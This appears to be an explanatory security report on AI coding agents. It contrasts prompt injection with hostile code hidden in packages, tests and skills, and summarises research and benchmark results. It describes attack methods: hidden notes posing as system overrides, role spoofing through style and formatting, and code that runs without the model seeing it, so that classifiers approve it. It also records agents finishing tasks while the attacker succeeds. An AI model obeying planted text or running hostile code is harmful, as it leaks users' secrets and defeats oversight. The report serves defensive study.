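# Trojan-style code execution and prompt injection in security claims about AI agents

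## How coding agents work and what the two kinds of attack are

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files and web pages, writes code and runs commands until it finishes a task for its user. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. An agent handles a lot of material written by strangers, who can use that material to attack it in two ways. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text that the model follows as if its user had written it, so the agent starts working towards something the user never asked for. In trojan-style code execution, the attacker hides malicious code in material the agent handles, and the code runs while the agent continues the user's own task.

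In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most new Claude Code sessions. In this mode, a classifier (a separate model that allows or blocks each action) approves routine actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack in an outside firm's prompt injection test succeeded in auto mode. The post also recommends the mode because it makes it practical to leave a model running for hours on a large task.

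The test's finding that no prompt injection succeeded does not settle whether the agent is safe to leave running on untrusted material, such as an unvetted project from the internet. Anthropic's post acknowledges that auto mode relies on classifiers and "does not eliminate risk". In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wanted independent confirmation of the result. He was particularly concerned about a malicious third-party package, and was not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against one. His example also includes an instruction to the agent, so it mixes the two kinds of attack. Later that month, a security researcher demonstrated an attack on auto mode in which the model never followed a malicious instruction, as Willison (2026) agreed in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* after a reader pointed it out.

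### The agent loop on one small task

Following an agent through a harmless task helps explain how that is possible. Suppose a developer downloads an open-source project, finds that one of its tests fails, and asks an agent to fix it. (A test is a program that checks whether other code behaves as it should.) The language model can't do this alone because it only takes in and produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, builds the model's input, carries out the requests in its output, and applies permissions. In the words of Anthropic's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

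The work then goes roughly like this:

1. The harness builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It contains the developer's request, standing instructions from the vendor, a list of the available tools and some facts about the machine, such as the current folder.
2. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request that the harness do something. Here it asks the harness to run the project's tests.
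3. The harness runs them on the developer's computer and adds whatever they print to the end of the prompt. The output includes an error message about a function that returned the wrong value.
4. With this longer prompt as its input, the model asks to search for the function and then to read the file that holds it. The harness appends the file's contents.
5. The model asks for an edit, and then for another run of the tests. They pass.
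6. The model writes a short message to the developer and requests nothing more, which ends the turn.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives nearly this sequence for a request to fix failing tests, and Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the same cycle at OpenAI. The terms are not quite settled. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same piece of software, while the researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, uses "agent" for the whole loop and "harness" for the scaffold around it. Raschka's usage is more convenient for security, where it matters a good deal whether the model decided to do something or the surrounding software did it unasked.

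Bolin also explains that each new prompt begins with the entire previous one. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn, so a sentence from a file opened at the third call can still be part of the model's input at the three-hundredth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space. The model receives information about the computer only as text returned by these calls. When the agent runs tests, for example, the model receives only their printed output.

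### Where outside text and outside code come in

In the same task, the model reads text that strangers wrote. This includes the source file with its comments, the error message, since whoever wrote the test chose what it prints on failure, and any web page the model opens to look up documentation. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists other places, including bug reports, proposed code changes and the descriptions that third-party tools supply of themselves.

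Some projects include a file of instructions for coding agents. The file is usually there for convenience, and might tell the agent how the project formats its code. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code loads its own version of this file as a user message at the start of a session, and can instead read the more general version that other agents use. If the user downloaded the project, someone they have never heard of may have written that message.

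All of this goes into the same prompt as the developer's request. In OpenAI's system, Bolin explains, each item is labelled with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Such labels guide the model's judgement, but nothing in the software enforces them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), traces many of the security weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

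Outside code enters at a different point, in step 3, when the harness runs the tests and so executes a stranger's program on the developer's computer. The tests load the project's code, which usually loads packages by other people, known as dependencies. The project may also have build scripts that run before the tests. The model makes only one tool call in this process, and it is the call the developer would have wanted.

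What code can do depends on the account it runs under. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can run any command that the user could run. If a dependency contains hostile code, that code has the same access unless something else confines it. The model receives the printed output, but a test can print that it passed regardless of what else it did.

The two attacks should be kept apart because a prompt injection has to get the model to act on planted text, while hostile code only has to run, and running code is a normal part of a coding agent's job. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would still run the tests when its user asked for a fix, and those tests could contain hostile code. A prompt injection also doesn't need hostile code, because the agent's legitimate tools may be enough to send a private file to the wrong place.

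An older copy of Anthropic's guide to sandboxing makes much the same distinction. Among the dangers that isolation reduces, it lists dependencies with harmful code and compromised build scripts separately from prompt injection, which it describes as attacks that trick Claude into running dangerous commands. An attack can combine the two kinds, since hostile code can print text for the model to read, and planted text can contain instructions to run hostile code.

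### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

NIST calls a prompt injection direct when the attacker is the system's main user, such as a customer who types text into a company's chatbot to override the company's instructions. An injection is indirect when a third party plants the text in a document, web page or other resource that the model will process while working for the user, who is often the victim. Developers who run a coding agent on their own machines have little reason to attack it, so indirect injection is the main concern for these agents. The test that Anthropic reported also used indirect injection.

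Small differences between definitions of prompt injection affect which attacks count. NIST's glossary entry, *prompt injection*, covers any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. It doesn't mention instructions, so one could stretch it to include a file that merely misinforms the model about a project. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* is narrower. It requires the attacker to be a third party, which excludes direct prompt injection, and to mislead the model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation. OpenAI likens this to phishing, the use of fake emails to trick people into giving away sensitive information.

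The most useful definition of prompt injection for judging security claims is the narrow one, in which the model follows an attacker's text as though it were an instruction from its user. This definition specifies what the attacker has to achieve, and so what a defence has to prevent, but its boundary is unclear. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than crude orders to disregard earlier instructions. A plausible story can steer a model without containing anything that looks like a command, so it can be hard to say where misleading information stops and instruction begins.

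### Trojans, and another meaning of the word

The classical trojan is much older than language models. NIST's *trojan horse* collects several definitions, and the plainest describes a useful or seemingly useful program with hidden malicious code that executes when the program is invoked. Another adds that the hidden function sometimes exploits the legitimate authorizations of whoever invokes the program. This fits coding agents well because the harness starts the program under the user's account to carry out the user's request, so the attacker does not have to break in.

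An attacker using a classical trojan had to tempt a person into running a particular program, whereas a coding agent runs programs on the developer's behalf. A developer who asks an agent to get a project working has in effect asked it to run many programs, most of which the developer will never look at. The term is "trojan-style" rather than "trojan" because the hostile part need not be a complete program. It may be one component alongside hundreds that do what they are supposed to.

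Machine learning researchers use "trojan" differently. NIST uses the term for a malicious modification of a model that is hard to detect and changes the model's behaviour when an attacker supplies a rare signal, called a trigger. "Backdoor" is the more common name. NIST says attackers could plant one by slipping poisoned examples into training data or by publishing a ready-made model that already contains it. It also notes that researchers have found backdoors that persist through later fine-tuning and safety training.

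Trojan-style code execution is different from a backdoored model, which would also be a serious problem for a coding agent. A backdoor is in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Trojan-style code execution works even when the weights are sound, because the hostile code is in the files the agent handles. Ruling out a backdoor requires examining the model or its origin, which would not show whether the next package the agent installs is safe.

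### Permission prompts, sandboxes and success rates

A permission prompt is the harness's request for the user's approval before it carries out a tool call. According to Anthropic's security documentation, the harness in Claude Code's manual mode asks before the agent edits files, runs tests or executes commands, except for a built-in set of read-only commands. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these prompts, and suspects that many of them do so by reflex. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. In the failing-test example, even an attentive user would sensibly let the agent run the tests. The prompt shows a command, which may look entirely ordinary even when the program it starts is not.

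A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) to limit what running code can reach. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox restricts access to both files and the network. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, while the approval policy determines when it has to ask. Approval therefore affects whether a command starts, but Anthropic warns that an approved shell command in manual mode can still write anywhere the user's account can, unless a sandbox stops it. This makes sandboxing the more relevant protection against code whose hostile part nobody noticed. Anthropic also advises using virtual machines to run scripts when the content is untrusted.

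Readers who see an agent described as "sandboxed" still need to ask which parts of it the sandbox covers. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox applies to the built-in tool for running commands. Tools from outside servers, which users add to connect the agent to other services, must enforce their own limits.

A scenario is one test setting, with a task for the agent, an attack and a definition of success. Testers usually run each scenario several times because a model's behavior varies between runs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. In the test that Anthropic commissioned, an attack succeeded if it led to an action, such as leaking sensitive data, that would have been irreversible and potentially harmful to the user outside the test.

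Suppose testers write 50 scenarios, run each one ten times, and see five successful attacks. The attack success rate is 5 out of 500, or 1%. If every scenario uses planted instructions, that 1% doesn't measure the risk from hostile packages, because the testers never tried them. The average can also hide differences between the scenarios they did test. The five successes might be one success in each of five scenarios, or they might all come from a single scenario that works half the time. The second pattern is worse for users, because an attacker who finds that scenario can ignore the other 49.

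## How prompt injection changes what an agent is trying to do

In July 2026, someone filed a bug report with Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. On the web page it looked like an ordinary complaint about a crash, but the underlying text also contained a note that GitHub, which hosts the project, doesn't display to human readers. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found the note while searching about 143 million GitHub bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents. It was written for the agent that the project uses to spot duplicate reports, and it shows how a prompt injection is meant to work.

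First, the attacker's text has to enter the model's context. Here the agent's job was to read new reports, and anyone with a GitHub account can file one, so the attacker didn't need to break in. The model then has to treat the text as having authority it doesn't have, which is why the note was written to look like an official system override. If the model accepts the claim, its goal changes. The note described a fictitious maintenance mode in which the agent's only task was to check the system's integrity. Finally, the model makes a tool call that serves the attacker. In this case, the call would have copied an access token, which works like a password, to a place where later steps could leak it. The harness would have received that call in the same form as any other.

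A prompt injection can add a new goal while leaving the user's goal in place. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One of the emails contains invisible instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address before writing the drafts. An agent that obeys forwards the messages and then writes the drafts the user wanted, so a properly finished task is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

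Attacks like these are rare on GitHub so far. Nakibly and Babo counted 43 in bug reports and proposed changes, or about one in 3.3 million items. Of these, 44% tried to steal secrets and 37% tried to get the agent to do a side task. The remaining 19% tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by getting a screening agent to approve a report. Six showed signs of being security research. The count is a minimum, since the search covered only text that human readers can't see.

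### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, following instructions in a sentence it had been asked to translate into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the translation request and output something else, and GPT-3 did so even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and argued that this was a security problem, because developers were building products by joining their own instructions and other people's text into a single string.

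Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack that NIST also uses as a comparison. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database software never treats the data as part of the command. Willison wanted language models to have separate inputs for instructions and data too, but did not know whether anyone could build this. In April 2023 he added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

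In Goodside's examples, the user was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, examined what happens when someone else leaves malicious text where a model will retrieve it. They called this indirect prompt injection, and it doesn't require access to the victim's conversation. They demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. The Bing chatbot could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected it even when the user couldn't see them.

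In both accounts, the model follows the attacker's words. The failure is the same whether those words come through the chat window or a web page, though the route affects who can attack whom. In the 2023 paper, Greshake and colleagues write that retrieved prompts can act as "arbitrary code", which readers could mistake for trojan-style code execution. They mean it as an analogy, in which the model is the computer and English sentences are the program.

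### Why models mistake outside text for the user's

Modern systems label each part of a prompt with a role, which is the nearest thing to the separation Willison wanted. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that these labels fail because models infer the source of a passage mostly from how it sounds. A command on a web page can work because it reads like something a user would type, even though it is labeled as tool output.

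Testing this required a way to measure which source a model internally assigns to a passage. The researchers trained role probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input (the numbers it computes for each token, or piece of text). They used ordinary web text and put each passage under five different labels: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. Since the wording was the same every time, a probe could learn only the trace that the label leaves in the activations. For a token *t* with activations *h*, the probe gives a probability for each role. The paper's name for the probability that the text is the user's is "Userness":

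Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*)

They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across the four models tested, although it should have dropped to about zero if it depended only on the label. The probes were trained only on labels but still responded to style, which suggests that the models represent "labelled as the user" and "sounds like the user" in much the same way.

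In the next experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page in which the researchers had planted a request to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the request the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which included a statement that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the request's Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

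A framing that raises Userness might also be more persuasive for some other reason, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that confusion causes the failures. Ye and colleagues report that Userness still predicted success after they controlled for each framing's declared source, which gives the causal claim some support.

Their chat experiments are stronger evidence. The planted text imitated the model's own reasoning to justify a harmful request. Rewriting it to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the models were apparently not evaluating the argument at all.

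The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested leading commercial models without probing their internals. They found that models rely on both style and formatting that appears to mark where a message begins, in a mix that varies between models. Misleading content alone rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but false formatting did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content.

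Edelman and colleagues also measured how often models carried out malicious tasks in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents. They compared requests from the user with the same requests in planted text that imitated the user, because a model that refuses a task from anyone hasn't shown that it can tell the sources apart. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of the user's requests and 29.7% of the planted ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the sources better, complying with 34.8% and 22.0%. These figures don't estimate everyday risk, because the researchers could insert any characters into a tool's output, and some real tools filter them. In the test Anthropic commissioned, by contrast, Opus 5 was one of the models with no successful injections, but that test used other attacks and ran the models in auto mode.

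It is less clear whether the confusion is permanent. Edelman and colleagues point out that special markers, which outside text cannot reproduce, separate the messages in a prompt, and that even a two-layer network could learn to rely on them. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took the work of Ye and colleagues as confirmation that models cannot make the distinction, but that seems too strong. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to rely on the markers, because style and formatting nearly always lead to the right answer. Targeted training helps only partly. When Edelman and colleagues trained an open model to resist misleading content, it was still easy to fool with false formatting, and training it to resist false formatting didn't protect it from misleading content either.

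### Success rates in 2025 and since

The best-known numbers for coding agents come from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a testing framework called AIShellJack with 314 attacks, based on 70 techniques from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They planted each attack in a file of coding rules like those developers download to tell an agent how to format and organise code. They then asked the agent to revise a project according to those rules, with its commands approved automatically, and ran each test once.

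The 84% attack success rate was for the coding tool Cursor on the worst of five projects, though people often quote it as the result for both Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Cursor's rate on the other projects was as low as 66.9%. On the one project where the researchers compared the tools, the attack success rate against Copilot was 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against Cursor, it was 69.1% and 76.8% with the same two models.

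The test also favored the attacker. The user's request told the agent to follow the poisoned file, which gave the file some of the user's authority. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command close enough to the attacker's, even if the command didn't achieve its purpose, though a manual check found that about 90% of the successes fully carried out the intended action. AIShellJack is good evidence that the coding tools of mid-2025 readily obeyed planted instructions, but it provides little evidence about how today's models would handle an instruction in a file the user never mentioned.

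Later tests differ too much from AIShellJack to show a clear trend. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) measured "repository poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with a project's files. When the user asked the agent to run the tests, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4, 45.0% with GPT-5.5, and 12.5% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored only 11.8% in OpenCode, a different harness, so the success rate evidently depends on the whole system and not just the model. These figures may also include attacks that aren't prompt injection, because "repository poisoning" describes where the attacker puts the material, and a tampered test file could in principle do harm just by running.

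Nakibly and Babo provide a cleaner comparison of how models behave with and without planted instructions. They replayed the 43 real attacks from GitHub against five current models and reported success against only one, a small, fast model that carried out 19% of them. None succeeded when they removed the hidden comments before the model read the text.

Together, the results suggest that strong models have become much better at refusing the kinds of attack people post, but are still easy to confuse about who is speaking. Ye and colleagues draw a distinction that would explain this. A model can resist an injection because it recognises that the text came from a tool, or because the request resembles attacks from its training. Only recognising the source should protect it from unfamiliar kinds of attack.

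### The three layers Anthropic aims at prompt injection

Anthropic's defences act at different points in the sequence. Training affects whether the model treats planted text as instructions to follow. Anthropic said in 2025 that, during reinforcement learning, it shows the model simulated web pages containing injections and rewards it for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to comply. The trained model reads everything in its context, including the attack. It has no separate alarm that an outsider could inspect, so an outsider can see only whether it complies. Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension, with other safeguards also active, against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. It said this rate "still represents meaningful risk".

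According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the input probe scans the results of tool calls, such as file contents, web pages and command output, before the agent's model receives them. It looks for content that resembles an attempt to take over the agent's behaviour. When it finds some, it leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat the material as suspect and follow the user's request, but the model still decides what to do.

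Adding a warning presumably does less harm than blocking when the probe is wrong, and software projects contain plenty of text that a detector could wrongly flag. When Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for phrases typical of attacks, 116 of their 123 candidates were false alarms, including security reports that quoted attacks to discuss them. Detectors can also read a model's activations instead of searching for phrases. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic has described using linear probes this way to flag injected instructions for Opus 5. The detector that Edelman's group proposes looks for a more specific signal. The software always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm when the activations indicate that the model has mistaken some of that text for the user's. This separated attacks from clean text almost perfectly in their tests, but it can only catch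 attacks that involve impersonation.

The action classifier runs last, when the agent proposes a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups, and the project's instruction file for Claude. The harness removes tool results because hostile text would appear there. It also removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

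The classifier uses this to judge what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reads a file containing an instruction to send secret keys to a web address, and then tries to send them. The classifier isn't shown the file, but it can judge the action without it, because sending secrets to an outside address doesn't fit the user's request, whatever prompted the agent to try.

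Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an injection has redirected it, or the model has harmful goals of its own. The company tuned the classifier mainly on the first two, for which it had examples from internal use. It expects a block to work regardless of the cause, so the classifier does not, strictly speaking, detect prompt injection.

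Many actions never reach the classifier because the harness first applies the user's own permission rules and allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go through a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier evaluates it again, reasoning about the case before deciding. Some rules are absolute, such as the one against sending sensitive data outside. For others, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, the user can authorise an action by describing it specifically. For example, the agent may overwrite the project's shared history if the user asks for exactly that, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". The classifier ignores any auto mode settings in the project's own folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own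 exceptions.

Agents that delegate work need extra checks. When the main agent starts a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of a task, the subagent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does could look authorised. The classifier reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, and reviews the work when it finishes in case something the subagent read had redirected it.

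Anthropic argues that the probe and the classifier are much stronger together than either alone. An injection has to get past the probe, steer the agent, and still produce a tool call that the classifier, which never saw the planted text, judges safe and consistent with the user's request. The argument is good when an attack needs the agent to do something its user didn't ask for.

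## How hostile code runs while the agent does its user's task

When a user asks an agent to install a project or run its tests, any hostile code involved runs as part of that work, without changing the agent's goal. A checker such as Anthropic's action classifier can compare the tool call with the user's request, but in this case the two match.

Once hostile code is running, the attacker no longer needs the model. The code can send a stolen file out directly, whereas a prompt injection usually has to get the model to send it with a tool call, which gives the defences another chance to block the theft.

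### Packages, project files and skills

Installing a package copies its files and can also run some of its code. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, point out that Python's standard installer can execute arbitrary code during installation, and that no mainstream package manager treats this as a security-sensitive step. More code can run later, when a program imports the package (loads it for use). Installing one package can also bring in many others. The paper cites a study of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, in which installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

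An attacker who can change the project itself can put the hostile code in a build script or a test, without needing a package. The attacker might publish the project, get a harmful change accepted into someone else's project, or take over a maintainer's account.

Agent skills are a newer route for hostile code. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular kind of job, such as extracting tables from PDF files, and it often includes scripts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages to save space in the model's context. At startup, the model receives only each skill's name and description. If a skill seems relevant to the user's request, the agent reads its instructions, and it opens any further files only when it needs them. When the instructions call for a bundled script, the agent runs it and gets back the output,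 but the script's source code never enters the context.

In December 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks' CTRL group demonstrated an attack using a skill that claimed to convert images to GIFs. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, but returned harmless output to the agent, so the model had nothing to refuse. By early February 2026, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on one marketplace to twelve accounts. The skills were part of a criminal campaign called ClawHavoc, which installed password-stealing programs on Macs and Windows machines.

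Hostile code normally stays out of the model's context, but this isn't a technical limit, because a model that can read files can open a script before running it. In Claude Code, Bagmar and Saraf watched Claude Opus 4.8 download a suspicious package without installing it, read the code, see that it collected secrets, and refuse to go on. In a failed run on the same project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed the package and reported that setup was complete. Agents therefore miss hostile code mainly because they don't usually read it before running it. This is partly for efficiency, since reading every line of every dependency before running a test would make an agent very slow.

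Reviewing a skill before installing it can also fail. Li and colleagues' code execution category includes malicious scripts, instructions to fetch code from the internet (which overlap with prompt injection), and the "deferred dependency", in which a skill's script depends on an outside package without specifying an exact version. A reviewer can't find the hostile code at installation because it doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a hostile version of the package, and the next run installs it. Specifying an exact version prevents this with little effort. For scripts that are hostile from the start, Li and colleagues recommend a sandbox, but they note that some skills need broad access to files to do their legitimate work.

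### Planted text and hostile code in one benchmark

Most tests of agents use only planted instructions, so it is hard to compare that kind of attack with hostile code. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) included both. It tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small test balance. The attacks had five goals, including leaking private information, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency.

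The benchmark has 169 cases. In 150 of them, the researchers planted an instruction in an email, a local document or an online tutorial, and the user then gave the agent an ordinary request that led it there. In another 15, a stranger posted the instruction in a group chat that included the agent. The remaining four used what the paper calls "code-carried execution", in which the agent worked with a plausible software package and hostile code inside it ran when the agent imported it. An attack counted as successful only if it affected what happened and reached its goal. A language model judged this from the record of each run, and the researchers checked for traces such as sent emails and changed settings.

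| Model | Planted text in emails, documents and tutorials (150 cases) | Group chat (15 cases) | Code-carried execution (4 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 18.0% | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7% | 100% | 2 of 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.7% | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.0% | 100% | 4 of 4 |
| GLM-5 | 18.7% | 100% | 4 of 4 |

The group chat results mostly reflect a problem with OpenClaw. Its harness gave group messages the same role label as messages from the agent's owner, so the models had little basis for distinguishing them. Including those cases, the overall success rate of injected instructions ranges from 9.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 27.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

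Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all but one of the 150 planted texts, but hostile code succeeded in two of four cases on the same machine, with goals from the same list. This difference would be expected if the model resists planted instructions by recognising and refusing them, because the code contained no instruction to refuse.

With only four cases, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 85%, and all four cases used versions of the same package. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate how common such failures are, but it does show that the attack can work against a model that is very good at ignoring planted text.

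LivePI's subtitle calls it a test of "indirect prompt injection", and the paper includes the code cases under that name. This report's definition is narrower because it requires the model to follow the attacker's text. LivePI itself says the code "bypasses prompt-level injection detection" because it takes control by executing.

### What happens in poisoned projects

Coding In Poisoned Repos, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond the Payload* in August 2026, is much larger. The "repository poisoning" figures for Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code in the previous section come from this benchmark, and they are rates for hostile code. The researchers planted working code that tried to send a file from the test machine to a server they controlled. In their appendix, they call this a prompt injection benchmark too, but the attack could succeed without the model obeying any text.

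The researchers used 20 real open-source projects, five in each of four programming languages. In each run, the agent got one of four tasks: install and run the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug, or add a requested feature. The researchers phrased each request in one of four ways and gave the agent one of three sets of background instructions. They hid the hostile code either directly in a file that the task was likely to involve or in a separate script that this file would start. The main experiment ran each of the 1,920 combinations once, using Codex with GPT-5.4.

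An attack counted as successful if the researchers' server received the file. Separately, the researchers used another language model to check the record of each run for warnings, meaning that the agent had explicitly flagged the planted code or refused to run it. To test the model's accuracy, two people labelled 192 of the records. They found 20 warnings. The model also counted 20, but it missed three of theirs and wrongly included three others.

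| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Attacks succeeded over five times as often when the agent ran the tests as when it fixed a bug. The agent hardly ever gave a warning while fixing bugs, so greater alertness doesn't explain the difference. The planted code was in a test file for both tasks, so the most likely reason is that the agent ran that file less often when fixing a bug. Running the tests also had the highest attack success rate with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, although in OpenCode the rate was only slightly higher than for installing the project (13.1% against 12.2%).

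The difference in warnings between installing and testing is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that agents treat a configuration file as something to check and a test file as something to run. In one example, the agent noticed hostile code in a project's configuration file and warned about it before installing anything. When asked to test the same project, it ran a test file containing hostile code and kept fixing test failures without giving a warning. The explanation is plausible, but the hostile code was in a configuration file for the first task and a test file for the second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the file.

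Reading the file did not protect the agent much either. In the test-running cases without extra background instructions, the agent read the poisoned file 72.3% of the time. When it did, it gave a warning in only 11.3% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 51.3%. The figures imply that the attack succeeded in about 27% of the cases where the agent never opened the file. But they don't show whether the agent read the file before or after running it, so they don't establish that reading it makes the attack more likely to succeed.

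The agent often completed the user's task even when the attack succeeded. Across all the test-running cases, it completed the task in 68.7% of runs, but in only 34.9% did it do so without the attack succeeding. So in roughly a third of runs, the user got what they asked for and the attacker got the file. The exact share is uncertain because another table in the paper gives lower completion rates, but the pattern fits an attack that doesn't interfere with the user's task.

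The phrasing of the request affected the attack's success rate much less than the task did. The attack succeeded 25.8% of the time with plain phrasing, 21.1% with chatty and vague phrasing, 20.5% with terse phrasing and 26.5% with phrasing full of typing errors. Only the terse version differed from the plain one with statistical significance, and only barely. The researchers had picked these styles from a set of 15 because they gave the most distinctive results in a trial run, which makes small differences less convincing.

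The paper gives two possible explanations for the effect of terse requests. The agent may have explored the project more thoroughly and come across the planted code, or it may simply have done less. The second explanation fits the data better, because warnings didn't increase and the agent completed fewer tasks. In the example examined closely, the agent responded to a terse request by running two test commands instead of six, and it stopped before reaching the hostile code. Terse requests would be a poor security measure, since the agent also completes less of the user's work.

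In some runs, the agent had a set of ordinary skills plus explicit security rules, such as not executing unverified code. Warnings were more common in these runs than in runs with no extra instructions (14.8% against 10.5%), but the attack success rate was almost the same (22.3% against 22.6%). The researchers say that the warning often came too late to stop the code. Bagmar and Saraf also found late warnings with misnamed packages. In the part of their experiment that tested many package names, agents installed the wrong package 91 times and in 68 of those cases pointed out the problem afterwards, when a real attacker's code could already have run.

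All the agents in Coding In Poisoned Repos could act without asking for approval, so the results don't show how well permission prompts or auto mode would have worked. The hostile code was also simple and had only one goal. The rates are best used to compare tasks, not to predict how often a typical user would be harmed.

### Is this just ordinary malware?

One could object that none of this is specific to AI, because a developer who installs a poisoned package by hand runs the same code with the same access, and security researchers have studied such "supply chain" attacks for years. Bagmar and Saraf largely agree about the history. They describe how attackers published a package that replaced an internal component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The package stole login keys from anyone who ran the standard installation. They also cite research showing that developers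 choose packages by reputation and don't review the code.

The objection is right about the mechanism, and it is a good reason not to describe these attacks as a failure of the model's loyalty to its user. The attacks still matter to an agent's security, because the user suffers the same harm whoever typed the command. The remaining question is whether handing the work to an agent makes that harm more likely.

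Bagmar and Saraf argue that an agent removes the short pause in which a developer might notice an odd name or an unfamiliar source. They tested nine combinations of harness and model on twelve kinds of attack, many of which tampered with a project's setup instructions or its list of packages. The agents caught obvious misspellings of package names in 268 of 270 runs, and may well be more careful about spelling than people are. Bagmar and Saraf cite a measurement of 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks. But most combinations accepted packages from untrusted sources, and all of them installed versions with known security flaws in every run.

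The same model could also do well in one harness and badly in another. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a package from an untrusted local server in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a package from an outside server in none of ten runs in Claude Code, but in all ten in Copilot CLI. Neither harness was safer overall. These experiments had no human comparison group, so the value of the lost pause is still only a reasonable guess.

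Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that people don't inspect much of what agents do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Reviewing the finished code wouldn't reveal a hostile test that had already run and left no trace in that code.

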